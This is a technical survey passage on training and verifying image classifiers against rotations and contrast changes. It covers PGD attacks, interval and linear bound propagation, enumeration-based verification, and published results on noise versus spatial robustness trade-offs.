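# Training image classifiers to withstand rotations and contrast changes, and what GPU-based verification adds

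## Background: robust training, certification and two kinds of perturbation

An image classifier is a neural network that turns an image's pixel values into one score per class and picks the highest-scoring class. A network trained in the ordinary way can classify almost every new photograph correctly and still make mistakes when someone changes a photograph very slightly. An input altered on purpose to cause such an error is an adversarial example. Robust training methods try to keep a network's answer from changing under such alterations. Certification, or verification, is the attempt to prove that no allowed change to a particular image alters the network's answer, and a program that attempts these proofs is a verifier.

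Researchers choose which changes to an image are allowed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that most of the literature concerns norm-bounded perturbations, which allow any change as long as the pixel differences, measured by some norm, stay below a fixed size. With the L-infinity norm, each pixel may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

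A camera that tilts by five degrees, or a cloud that dims the scene, produces a different kind of change, one that alters many pixels together and that a few numbers describe completely. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) call such changes semantic perturbations in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations*. Semantic perturbations that move pixels to new positions, such as rotation, translation, scaling and shearing, are geometric transformations.

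Neither kind of perturbation contains the other. Noise of 8/255 cannot turn a black pixel white, but rotating a handwritten digit does so all along its edge. A rotation has only one degree of freedom, while noise on a 28×28 image from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784. Researchers built robust training tools for pixel noise, and those tools do much worse on rotations and contrast changes. One suspected cause is speed, since older verifiers could need minutes to prove a single image robust to rotation or translation, which is far too slow for a training loop. Verifiers that run on graphics processors (GPUs) make it possible to test how much of the problem was due to slow verification.

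### Training against the worst case

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write f for the network, θ for its weights, x for an image with label y, and S(x) for the set of all allowed perturbed versions of x. The loss L is a number that grows as the score of the right class falls behind the others. Robust training then looks for weights that solve

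min over θ of E [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

where E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst allowed version of this image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network trains on the worst versions. If the inner maximum is small for an image, then every allowed perturbation of that image has a small loss, so the formula really does express a guarantee.

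Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a network of useful size. Computing it is NP-hard even for L-infinity noise. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) mentions an exact solver that could take several hours on a single input to a network with 300 neurons. Training therefore has to replace the inner maximum with either an estimate that may be too low or one that may be too high.

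### Searching for a bad input

Adversarial training uses the low number. It searches S(x) for an input with a high loss and trains on whatever it finds. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the set, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects the result back into the set:

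x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

For L-infinity noise the projection Π only has to clamp each pixel to the range from x − ε to x + ε.

How well PGD works depends on the loss landscape it searches. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many widely spread local maxima, but the loss at those maxima was nearly the same. One run is therefore about as good as another, which is the main empirical reason to trust PGD against pixel noise. However, this finding is about L-infinity balls and doesn't automatically carry over to a set of rotated images.

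Even for pixel noise, the search for adversarial examples can miss some. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an "eight" that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a "two". Adversarial training can give a network that resists every attack anyone has tried, but it gives no guarantee about the inputs that the search missed.

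### Bounding the loss from above

Certified training uses the high number. It computes bounds on the network's scores that hold for every input in S(x), and from them an upper bound on the worst loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set the two substitutes side by side, and the true value lies between them:

loss found by search ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

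The right-hand side is the ordinary loss computed with the lower bound for the correct class's score and the upper bound for every other class's score. This pessimistic loss is a function of the weights with usable gradients, so gradient descent can reduce it. Gowal and colleagues minimise κ times the loss on the clean image plus (1 − κ) times the pessimistic loss. They start at κ = 1 and ε = 0 and change both gradually, because training was unstable otherwise.

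The cheapest way to get the bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP). Each neuron carries a lower bound l and an upper bound u. For an affine layer with weights W and bias b, IBP converts them to a centre μ = (u + l)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2 and computes

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r,  l′ = μ′ − r′,  u′ = μ′ + r′

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. For a ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values by zero, the new bounds are max(0, l) and max(0, u). All of this costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

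Linear bound propagation is tighter. CROWN (the method of Zhang and colleagues), DeepPoly and symbolic interval propagation are versions of it. Here each neuron carries two linear functions of the network's input, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. For an affine layer the new lower function is

lower′ = W⁺ · lower + W⁻ · upper + b

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, and the upper function swaps the roles. A ReLU whose input z has l ≥ 0 passes everything through unchanged, and one with u ≤ 0 returns zero. In between, when l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose the bend:

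λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ anywhere from 0 to 1

CROWN and DeepPoly substitute linear bounds backwards, from the output layer to the input, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and setting each input to whichever end of its range is worse gives the function's extreme value over a box of inputs. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network of 10,000 neurons.

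A network small enough to do by hand shows the difference. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, use one with two neurons per layer and two inputs, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. Its first layers compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  o₁ = h₁ + h₂,  o₂ = h₁ − h₂

IBP bounds both sums before the ReLU by [−2, 2], so it bounds h₁ and h₂ by [0, 2] and o₁ by [0, 4]. But h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both be large, and the true range of o₁ is [0, 2]. IBP's bound is loose because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same x₂. Linear bounds keep part of this dependence. The upper lines are h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, and adding them cancels x₂, which gives o₁ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. For o₂ both methods give [−2, 2], which is exact.

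Suppose o₁ is the score of a wrong class and the right class always scores 3.5. Linear bounds can then prove that the answer is safe, but IBP cannot. If the right class always scores 2.5 instead, the answer is still safe but neither method can prove it, so a failed proof does not show that a bad input exists.

### Splitting the range

Another way to tighten the bound on o₁ is to cut the range of x₂ into pieces and run IBP on each. With two pieces, [−1, 0] and [0, 1], the upper bound drops from 4 to 3, which matches the linear bound. In general, pieces of width h give an upper bound of 2 + h, so twenty pieces give 2.1. A property that holds on every piece holds on the whole range, so the method remains sound.

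Parameter splitting divides the range of angles or contrast factors into small intervals and proves each separately. This is practical for a rotation, which has only one range to divide, but not as a general method for pixel noise, where halving the range of each of 784 pixels makes 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) observe in *Certified geometric robustness* that all the geometric verifiers they compare use splitting, and that the tools with fast, loose bounds rely on it most. With small enough intervals even IBP becomes nearly exact, so for one parameter and an image that is robust with some margin, a loose bound makes the proof slower but does not rule it out. Splitting is harder with several parameters, because the number of pieces multiplies with each one.

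### Accuracy, clean and certified

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the classification correct under every perturbation in the stated set. Raising one tends to lower the other, and Kaulen and colleagues argue that reporting a single pair of numbers per method can be misleading, since a different setting of κ, or of a similar weight, would have given a different pair.

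A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. IBP and linear bound propagation are sound but incomplete, so a better verifier can raise the certified accuracy of the same network. Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a weaker method if the solver timed out, and counted every image still unresolved as vulnerable. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which can be too low, and accuracy under attack, which can be too high.

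Some methods, mainly randomized smoothing, give guarantees that hold only with high probability. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over many randomly perturbed copies of it. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) call such methods unsound because they can occasionally label a vulnerable image as robust.

### Formulas for contrast and rotation

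Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A contrast change α and a brightness change β turn a pixel x into

x′ = min(1, max(0, (1 + α)·x + β))

The outer functions clip the result to the valid range. The same α and β apply to every pixel of the image.

A rotation takes two steps. Measure positions from the centre of the image, u to the right and v upwards. For each position (u, v) in the new image, the inverse rotation by the angle φ gives the place in the old image that the value comes from:

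u′ = u cos φ + v sin φ,  v′ = v cos φ − u sin φ

Working backwards in this way gives every new pixel a value. The other geometric transformations differ only in this step. For example, a translation subtracts the shift, and a scaling divides both coordinates by the scale factor.

The point (u′, v′) usually falls between pixels, so the second step interpolates. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, takes

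new value = Σ x(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − n|)

over all old pixels (m, n). At most four terms are nonzero, those for the corners of the grid cell that contains the point. Take the pixel ten places to the right of the centre and rotate by 3 degrees. Its source is (9.99, −0.52), so the new value is about 47 per cent the old value at that position, 52 per cent the value of the pixel just below, and a trace of the two pixels to their left.

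### What "non-differentiable" means here

The term "non-differentiable" covers quite different situations, and in most of them non-differentiability explains less of the difficulty of these perturbations than it seems to.

With bilinear interpolation, a pixel of the rotated image is a continuous function of the angle. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that this function is smooth while the source point stays inside one grid cell and has a kink where the point crosses into the next. For the pixel ten places from the centre, the first kink after zero is at 5.7 degrees, and there are five before 30 degrees. The derivative exists everywhere else, and Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) gave a formula for it in *Spatial Transformer Networks* and used it to train networks that rotate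 and rescale their own inputs. ReLUs also have a kink, and gradient descent routinely trains ReLU networks, so kinks alone cannot be why a gradient attack on the angle fails.

Even where a derivative exists, it can be a poor guide. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows that under bilinear interpolation the gradient depends only on differences between directly neighbouring pixels of the original image. In the paper's work on aligning images, this misrepresented larger changes, most severely when the image was also shrunk considerably. For the pixel in the example, the derivative near zero degrees reflects the pixel directly below and carries no information about the value four rows down that arrives at around 25 degrees.

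With clipping, a pixel of value 0.8 reaches white at α = 0.25 and stops responding to further increases in contrast, so its derivative is zero beyond that point. Other pixels may still respond, so the whole image rarely stops changing at once. Clipping adds nothing new for a verifier that already handles ReLU, since min(1, max(0, z)) equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). For a fixed image, z is linear in α and β, so a contrast change is in effect one more small layer in front of the network.

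Rounding is the worst case for gradients. If the program copies the nearest old pixel instead of interpolating, the pixel in the example keeps its value until 2.9 degrees and then jumps. Rounding values to 8 bits makes the response to contrast and brightness a step function too. The derivative is zero on every step and undefined at every jump, so it gives PGD on the exact function no direction to move in.

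Yet exact verification can be simplest when the image changes only at jumps, because there are finitely many different images and a program can try them all. This enumeration doesn't use gradients, so it isn't affected by the bad gradients that hurt a gradient-based search. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, took this approach with a tool called VeriVis. They showed that at most 95,496 angles cover every distinct rotation of a 299×299 image between −2 and 2 degrees, when pixels move only to whole positions. For contrast, 256×256 values are enough, and for brightness, 511. VeriVis doesn't need access to the network's internals, and it proved the property for 31.7 per cent of images on average across the systems and transformations they tested.

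### Other possible sources of difficulty

If kinks are not the main problem, the shape of the loss landscape might be. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) plotted the loss against rotation and translation and found many local maxima of low value, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found maxima of nearly equal height for pixel noise. A search that climbs to the nearest maximum can therefore stop well short of the worst case, even with exact gradients.

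Another candidate is the shape of the perturbed set. All rotations of one image form a curved path in the space of images. Cohen and colleagues call the exact set intractable to compute, so a verifier encloses it in something simpler. The simplest enclosure is a box with one interval per pixel, but the box also contains images that no single rotation produces, because their pixels take values from different angles. For a brightness shift of up to ε, the box is exactly the L-infinity ball of radius ε if clipping is ignored, so IBP gives the same bounds for both. For rotations, linear bounds on each pixel as a function of the angle follow the path more closely than a box does.

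Geometric transformations also make the enclosure harder to compute. For L-infinity noise, the bounds are each pixel's value minus ε and plus ε. For a geometric transformation, each pixel needs its own calculation. When Yang and colleagues scale a 3×3 image by up to 2 per cent either way, the centre pixel stays at exactly 0.49, while a corner pixel of 0.55 gets the interval from 0.53 to 0.57. In a larger image, pixels far from the centre can move across several grid cells while those near it stay in one, so the sequence of operations differs from pixel to pixel, which kept earlier verifiers from processing the pixels in parallel. Yang and colleagues identify this step, which comes before the network is involved, as the main bottleneck of those verifiers. A GPU can speed up this step directly. It can also help with the shape of the set, since a faster verifier can split the angle range into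 more and smaller pieces, but it does not remove low local maxima from the path of a gradient search.

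## Searching for the worst rotation: where gradient attacks and norm-based training fall short

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, a study of how easily small rotations and shifts fool ordinary classifiers, found that gradient searches over rotations get stuck at low maxima. Engstrom and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Black pixels fill any area left empty.

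The experiments compared three attackers. The gradient attacker starts from a random angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to those three numbers, and takes 200 steps in the direction that increases the loss, each 1 per cent of the allowed range. The "worst of k" attacker draws k random transformations, with k = 10 here, and keeps the one with the highest loss. Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which gives 775 versions of each image. Only the gradient attacker needs access to the network's internals.

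The table gives the percentage of test images that ordinarily trained networks still classified correctly.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search, 775 points | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with gradients alone would have given a robust accuracy of 63 per cent, when it was below 3 per cent.

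Cropping doesn't explain the low accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that no part of the picture could leave the frame, grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 per cent on ImageNet. Rotation did more harm than shifting: on CIFAR-10, 24.7 per cent of images were classified correctly under every rotation on the grid, compared with 66.2 per cent under every shift. Combining the two did much more harm than either alone.

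### Why ten random draws beat 200 gradient steps

The gradient attack stops early because of the shape of the loss. Its steps are long enough, since 200 steps of 1 per cent could cross the whole range twice. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues saw fewer of the low maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction. They also recorded which angles fooled an ImageNet network for 50 random photographs. These angles often formed several separate bands with correct answers in between, so a search climbing within one band gets no information about the others.

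Random draws don't care about the shape of the loss, only about how much of the range is bad. If a share p of all transformations fools the network on some image, then k independent draws find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Ten draws (k = 10) have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one bad transformation when p = 0.2, and an 18 per cent chance when p = 0.02. Most images had only a few bad transformations, but for a significant fraction of images at least a fifth of the grid was bad. Ten draws find a bad transformation for nearly all the images in the second group and miss many in the first, which roughly matches the table.

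Gradients sometimes help. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L-infinity noise, the gradient attack cut accuracy to 33.2 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for one random transformation, possibly because that training also makes the loss change more smoothly with the angle. Trying ten random transformations was still more effective, cutting accuracy to 19.4 per cent, and the grid search cut it to 6.0 per cent.

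### What different kinds of training achieved

The next table shows accuracy without an attack and under grid search for networks that differ only in how Engstrom and colleagues trained them. "Random augmentation" applies one random transformation from the allowed range to each training image. "Worst of 10" draws ten such transformations per image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
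|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 / 26.0 | 92.6 / 2.8 | 76.0 / 31.4 |
| L-infinity adversarial | 98.7 / 1.2 | 80.2 / 6.0 | – |
| Random augmentation | 99.5 / 95.8 | 90.0 / 58.9 | 66.0 / 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 99.5 / 97.3 | 91.3 / 69.2 | 76.1 / 52.8 |

Training against pixel noise barely helped on CIFAR-10 and made results much worse on MNIST. The harm on MNIST came from shifts. The noise-trained network scored 34.1 per cent under shifts alone, compared with 89.8 per cent for the ordinary network, while the two were about equal under rotations alone.

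Plain augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a lot on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised accuracy under grid search by less than two points and lowered clean accuracy by ten. The ordinary ImageNet network was already trained with some augmentation, since the standard recipe includes random crops. Without those crops, its accuracy under grid search was 16.5 per cent.

Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy under grid search by more than 20 points without reducing clean accuracy. It made training only about six times slower, since it adds forward passes but no extra backward passes. Engstrom and colleagues then let the network vote over several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each test image. Combined with training over a somewhat larger range of transformations, voting brought CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and their best ImageNet figure was 56 per cent.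 Voting alone lowered the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 26.0 to 18.8 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues expected a more reliable way of finding the worst transformation during training to help further, but a full grid search could multiply training time by 100 or 1,000.

### Can one network have both kinds of robustness?

Images from a tilted camera also contain noisy pixels, so a network should ideally withstand both rotation and noise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) argue in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this involves a trade-off, and they give a proof and measurements.

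The proof concerns artificial data. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²),  xᵢ ~ N(yα/√d, 1) for i = 1, …, d

Here N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. With d = 784 and α = 2, the strong feature alone gives the right label 97.7 per cent of the time. Each weak feature is nearly useless on its own, with a mean of ±0.07 and a standard deviation of 1. But the sum of the weak features has a mean of ±56 and a standard deviation of 28, so it also gives the right label 97.7 per cent of the time.

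If an attacker can add noise of up to 2α/√d, about 0.14, to every feature, they can push every weak feature the wrong way and move the mean of the sum from 56 to −56. A classifier that relies on the sum is then wrong 97.7 per cent of the time. A change of 0.14 barely affects the strong feature, x₀, so a classifier has to rely on x₀ to resist noise.

Rotations and shifts have the opposite effect. Think of the features as pixels on a grid. The weak ones are interchangeable, so moving them around changes nothing, but the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions (49, for shifts of up to 3 pixels), and a classifier that looks for it in its usual place finds a weak feature there instead. Adding up all 49 positions is little help, because the strong feature's signal of 1 then sits in noise of about 7, which is √49. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for any classifier, the average of its error rate under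 noise and its error rate under rotations and shifts is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For large N, no classifier does much better than guessing on both.

Photographs aren't like this, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that such simple distributions don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this. With noise of 4/255 and the same rotations and shifts as before, a network trained only against noise kept 71.0 per cent accuracy under noise and 8.9 per cent under the worst transformation on the grid. A network trained only against rotations and shifts kept 0.0 per cent under noise and 82.5 per cent under the worst transformation. When they ran both attacks on every training image and trained on whichever gave the higher loss, the network kept 69.6 per cent under noise and 75.2 per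 cent under rotations and shifts, and it classified 65.7 per cent of images correctly under each of the two attacks.

Without any trade-off, that last number could have been 71.0, so the loss is about five points. On MNIST it is about eight (83.8 per cent instead of 91.4). Not all of this loss is inevitable. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a program could detect the corners and send the image to whichever specialised network suits it. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this rule would reach the best possible average over the two attacks, yet training on both didn't produce it.

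An attacker can also combine the two, for instance by using half the rotation range and half the noise. This lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on both from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent, and that of the MNIST network from 83.8 to 62.6. A network that resists each attack separately may therefore still fail when an image is both rotated and noisy.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, found a much steeper price, under rather different conditions. They allowed rotations of up to 180 degrees and noise of 8/255, and measured accuracy under random rotations instead of the worst ones. These are their results for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10:

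| Training | Clean | Random rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| PGD against noise | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Both together | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Random rotations, then a curriculum of both | 66.6 | 63.0 | 37.2 |

Training on rotations and noise one after the other failed, because the network lost in the second stage what it had learned in the first. The curriculum in the last row raises the difficulty of both whenever the learning rate drops, with rotations going from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees and noise from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. It beats training on both from the start in every column, but its clean accuracy is still more than 18 points lower than with rotation training alone.

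Their theorem is also about artificial data with one strong feature, but here the strong feature stays put under rotation, like a centre pixel. It agrees with the label with probability p. Kamath and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy s on rotated inputs has accuracy of at most

1 − (1 − p)s/p

under noise. The reason is that noise can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other, so whatever accuracy a classifier gains from them, it loses under attack. How much this matters depends entirely on p. If p = 0.6, then 97 per cent accuracy on rotated inputs leaves at most 35 per cent under noise. If p = 0.9 the limit is 89 per cent, and a classifier that looks at nothing but the strong feature scores 90 per cent on both. Since photographs have no obvious p, the theorem shows that a conflict is possible and leaves its size to experiments.

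Those experiments agree that a jointly trained network usually does worse than specialised ones. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also found that its best jointly trained network fell short of specialised ones in every setting except noise applied on top of a rotation and shift. The gap varies a lot, though, and looks modest for rotations within 30 degrees.

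### Cheap search and the gaps in the grid

The failure of gradients arguably matters little for rotations, because a rotation with a shift has only three dimensions and an attacker can try many combinations. Pixel noise has too many dimensions to search without gradients. Training against rotations therefore takes less computation than training against noise. Ten-step PGD, which Kamath and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, adds ten forward and ten backward passes to every training step, while worst-of-10 adds nine or ten forward passes.

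I think this reply is right about attacks with few parameters, and the worst-of-10 results support it.

Grid search works less well as the number of parameters grows. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a six-parameter spatial attack that covers scaling and cropping as well as rotation and shifts. A grid with 31 values for each parameter would have 888 million points.

Even with three parameters, a grid search can miss the worst transformation. If the grid's angles are two degrees apart, the worst angle can be up to one degree from the nearest grid point. A one-degree rotation moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by 0.3 pixels in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and by 2.6 pixels in a 299-pixel ImageNet image. The ImageNet grid's shifts are also 12 pixels apart, so the worst shift can be up to 6 pixels from the nearest grid point both horizontally and vertically.

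*Lost in Translation* (2024) shows why gaps of this size matter. It reviews repeated findings that convolutional networks often change their answer when an image moves by a single pixel, and finds that DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large pretrained image models, also react to shifts too small to notice. A finer grid can therefore only lower the accuracies measured by grid search, such as the 52.8 per cent for worst-of-10 training on ImageNet.

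### Enumerating every distinct image

VeriVis, the tool by Pei and colleagues, covers every angle in a range for programs that move pixels only to whole positions. As the angle grows, each pixel travels along a circle around the centre, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis computes the angles where this happens for all pixels and sorts them. All angles between two consecutive values produce the same image, so VeriVis runs the network once per interval.

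The number of critical angles follows from the geometry. The further a pixel is from the centre, the more lines it crosses, and four pixels that a quarter turn maps onto one another share their critical angles. For an n×n image and rotations of up to θ radians either way, this gives about

θn³/4

For two degrees the formula gives 98,000 angles at n = 224 and 233,000 at n = 299. Pei and colleagues list 95,496 and 225,552 in their table of counts. (Their introduction attaches the figure of 95,496 to 299×299 images instead, but the geometry supports the table.)

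For ten test images per network, they counted the angles within those two degrees at which the network's top answer differed from its answer on the original image. The average was about 9,800 for ResNet-50 and 25,300 for VGG-19, or 10 and 27 per cent of all the angles tested. A grid with two-degree steps has only three points in this range, including the unrotated image. Some of the changed answers may be due to the jagged edges left by copying whole pixels, which a real camera wouldn't produce.

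Pei and colleagues also report that enumeration found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient-based search in a brightness test. That ratio overstates enumeration's advantage, since a gradient search follows one path and needs only one violation to succeed. Comparing the number of images each method fooled would be fairer.

The computation needed for enumeration grows quickly. Checking one image for rotations of up to two degrees took 12 minutes with VGG-19 on a laptop with a GPU. The number of images to test grows roughly in proportion to the range, so 30 degrees would mean about 1.4 million images and three hours. For combined transformations, VeriVis tests every pair of critical values. Adding the 400 shifts that Pei and colleagues consider to the two-degree rotation gives 38 million images, which would take 2.6 days at the laptop's speed of 5.9 milliseconds each. A current GPU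 would be much faster, but every added parameter multiplies the number of images again. Pei and colleagues' run on all 100,000 ImageNet test images covered only transformations that need little computation, such as reflection, which has three variants.

Interpolation is the harder limit. With bilinear interpolation and unrounded pixel values, the image changes at every angle, so there is no finite list of images to check. Batten and colleagues make this distinction between VeriVis and methods for continuous ranges, which need sound bounds that hold for a whole interval of angles.

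### Do current models still fail?

The networks in these experiments are old, but recent measurements suggest that the problem persists in at least the smaller open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models are much larger than the older networks and were trained on far more data.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions about images. Each image was rotated in two ways, among other minor changes meant to preserve its meaning. The model's answer changed in 12.2 per cent of the trials, and 16.6 per cent of images had at least one changed answer. Two rotations per image are a very weak search, and a grid that included them would find the same share of affected images or a higher one.

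Most of rotation's effect is not visible in overall accuracy. Based on the reported counts, in 6,986 trials rotation turned 390 correct answers into wrong ones and 262 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy fell by less than two points, from 61.7 to 59.8 per cent, but about 9 per cent of the originally correct answers became wrong.

Larger models weren't steadier. Going from 2 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 61.7 to 65.4 per cent, but the share of images for which at least one perturbation of any type changed the answer also rose, from 37.6 to 47.6 per cent. Gemma-3 showed the same pattern between 4 and 12 billion parameters. These shares include changes caused by pasting text onto the image, the most disruptive perturbation, so they don't isolate the effect of rotation. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest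 commercial models of late 2026.

Two other results from 2026 are weaker evidence. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), seven open models had to predict what a piece of text would look like after a half turn, and none got more than about 6 per cent right. Imagining a rotation is a different skill from withstanding a small one. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, reports that Gemma-3 described rotated images inconsistently and that fine-tuning on rotated examples fully corrected this. The test was qualitative and didn't search for the worst angle, where accuracy can be much lower. In the older ImageNet experiments, random augmentation gave 68.6 per cent accuracy on randomly transformed images and 32.9 per cent on the worst ones.

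## Contrast and colour changes under adversarial training

A search over contrast values has a much easier job than a search over angles. A contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor 1 + α, so until clipping sets in, the derivative of a pixel x with respect to α is simply x, however large the change. The slope of the loss is then one sum over the unclipped pixels:

dL/dα = Σ xᵢ · ∂L/∂x′ᵢ

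The loss can still rise and fall as α changes, because the network isn't linear. But α is the only parameter, so a program can try many values of it.

If a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying the image by 1.3 multiplies every score by 1.3, so the highest score stays highest. Real networks have biases, which training has tuned to images of ordinary contrast, and clipping flattens bright areas, so a contrast change can alter their predictions.

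### How large a 30 per cent change is

Lowering contrast by 30 per cent takes a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, a change of 76.5 steps on the 256-step brightness scale and nearly ten times the usual noise limit of 8. Raising contrast by 30 per cent moves pixels less because clipping caps them at white, but a pixel at 0.77 still moves 59 steps. If an image has a white pixel, lowering contrast by just over 3 per cent is enough to take the image outside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255.

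Other norms give similar results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If their root mean square is 0.5, a 30 per cent reduction has an L2 length (straight-line distance) of about 8.3. The longest change within the 8/255 ball has an L2 length of 1.7.

Training with a larger ε doesn't solve this. With ε = 0.3, an attacker could turn every pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same grey, which would erase much of a typical picture. A contrast change is just as large but keeps the picture recognisable, because it changes all the pixel values together.

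### What noise training does to fog and contrast

Noise training doesn't cover contrast changes, and it can make networks less accurate on them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks more accurate on noisy images and many blurred ones, but less accurate under fog and contrast changes. At the most severe contrast setting, it reduced accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent.

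In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues looked for the reason. They tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. The corruptions are fixed in advance, with no search for the worst one. In the table, "Gaussian" means that random, independent noise was added to the training images. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations, from which Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over the five levels.

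| Training | Clean | Contrast | Fog | Brightness | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 94.9 | 67.7 |
| Gaussian | 93.7 | 57.0 | 71.9 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 82.8 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 96.4 | 78.3 |

Gaussian noise clearly made contrast worse, and both kinds of noise training made fog worse. The evidence here that adversarial training hurts performance under contrast changes is weaker, because the adversarially trained network lost 10 points from its clean accuracy under those changes, while the ordinary network lost 14. Its lower contrast score therefore reflects its lower accuracy overall. Ford and colleagues' 30-point drop is harder to explain that way, but it comes from different networks and only the most severe setting.

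### The explanation by spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Independent noise contains all frequencies equally, while photographs consist mostly of low ones. When a contrast change turns a photograph x into x′, the difference x′ − x = αx is a faint copy of the photograph, so it also consists mostly of low frequencies.

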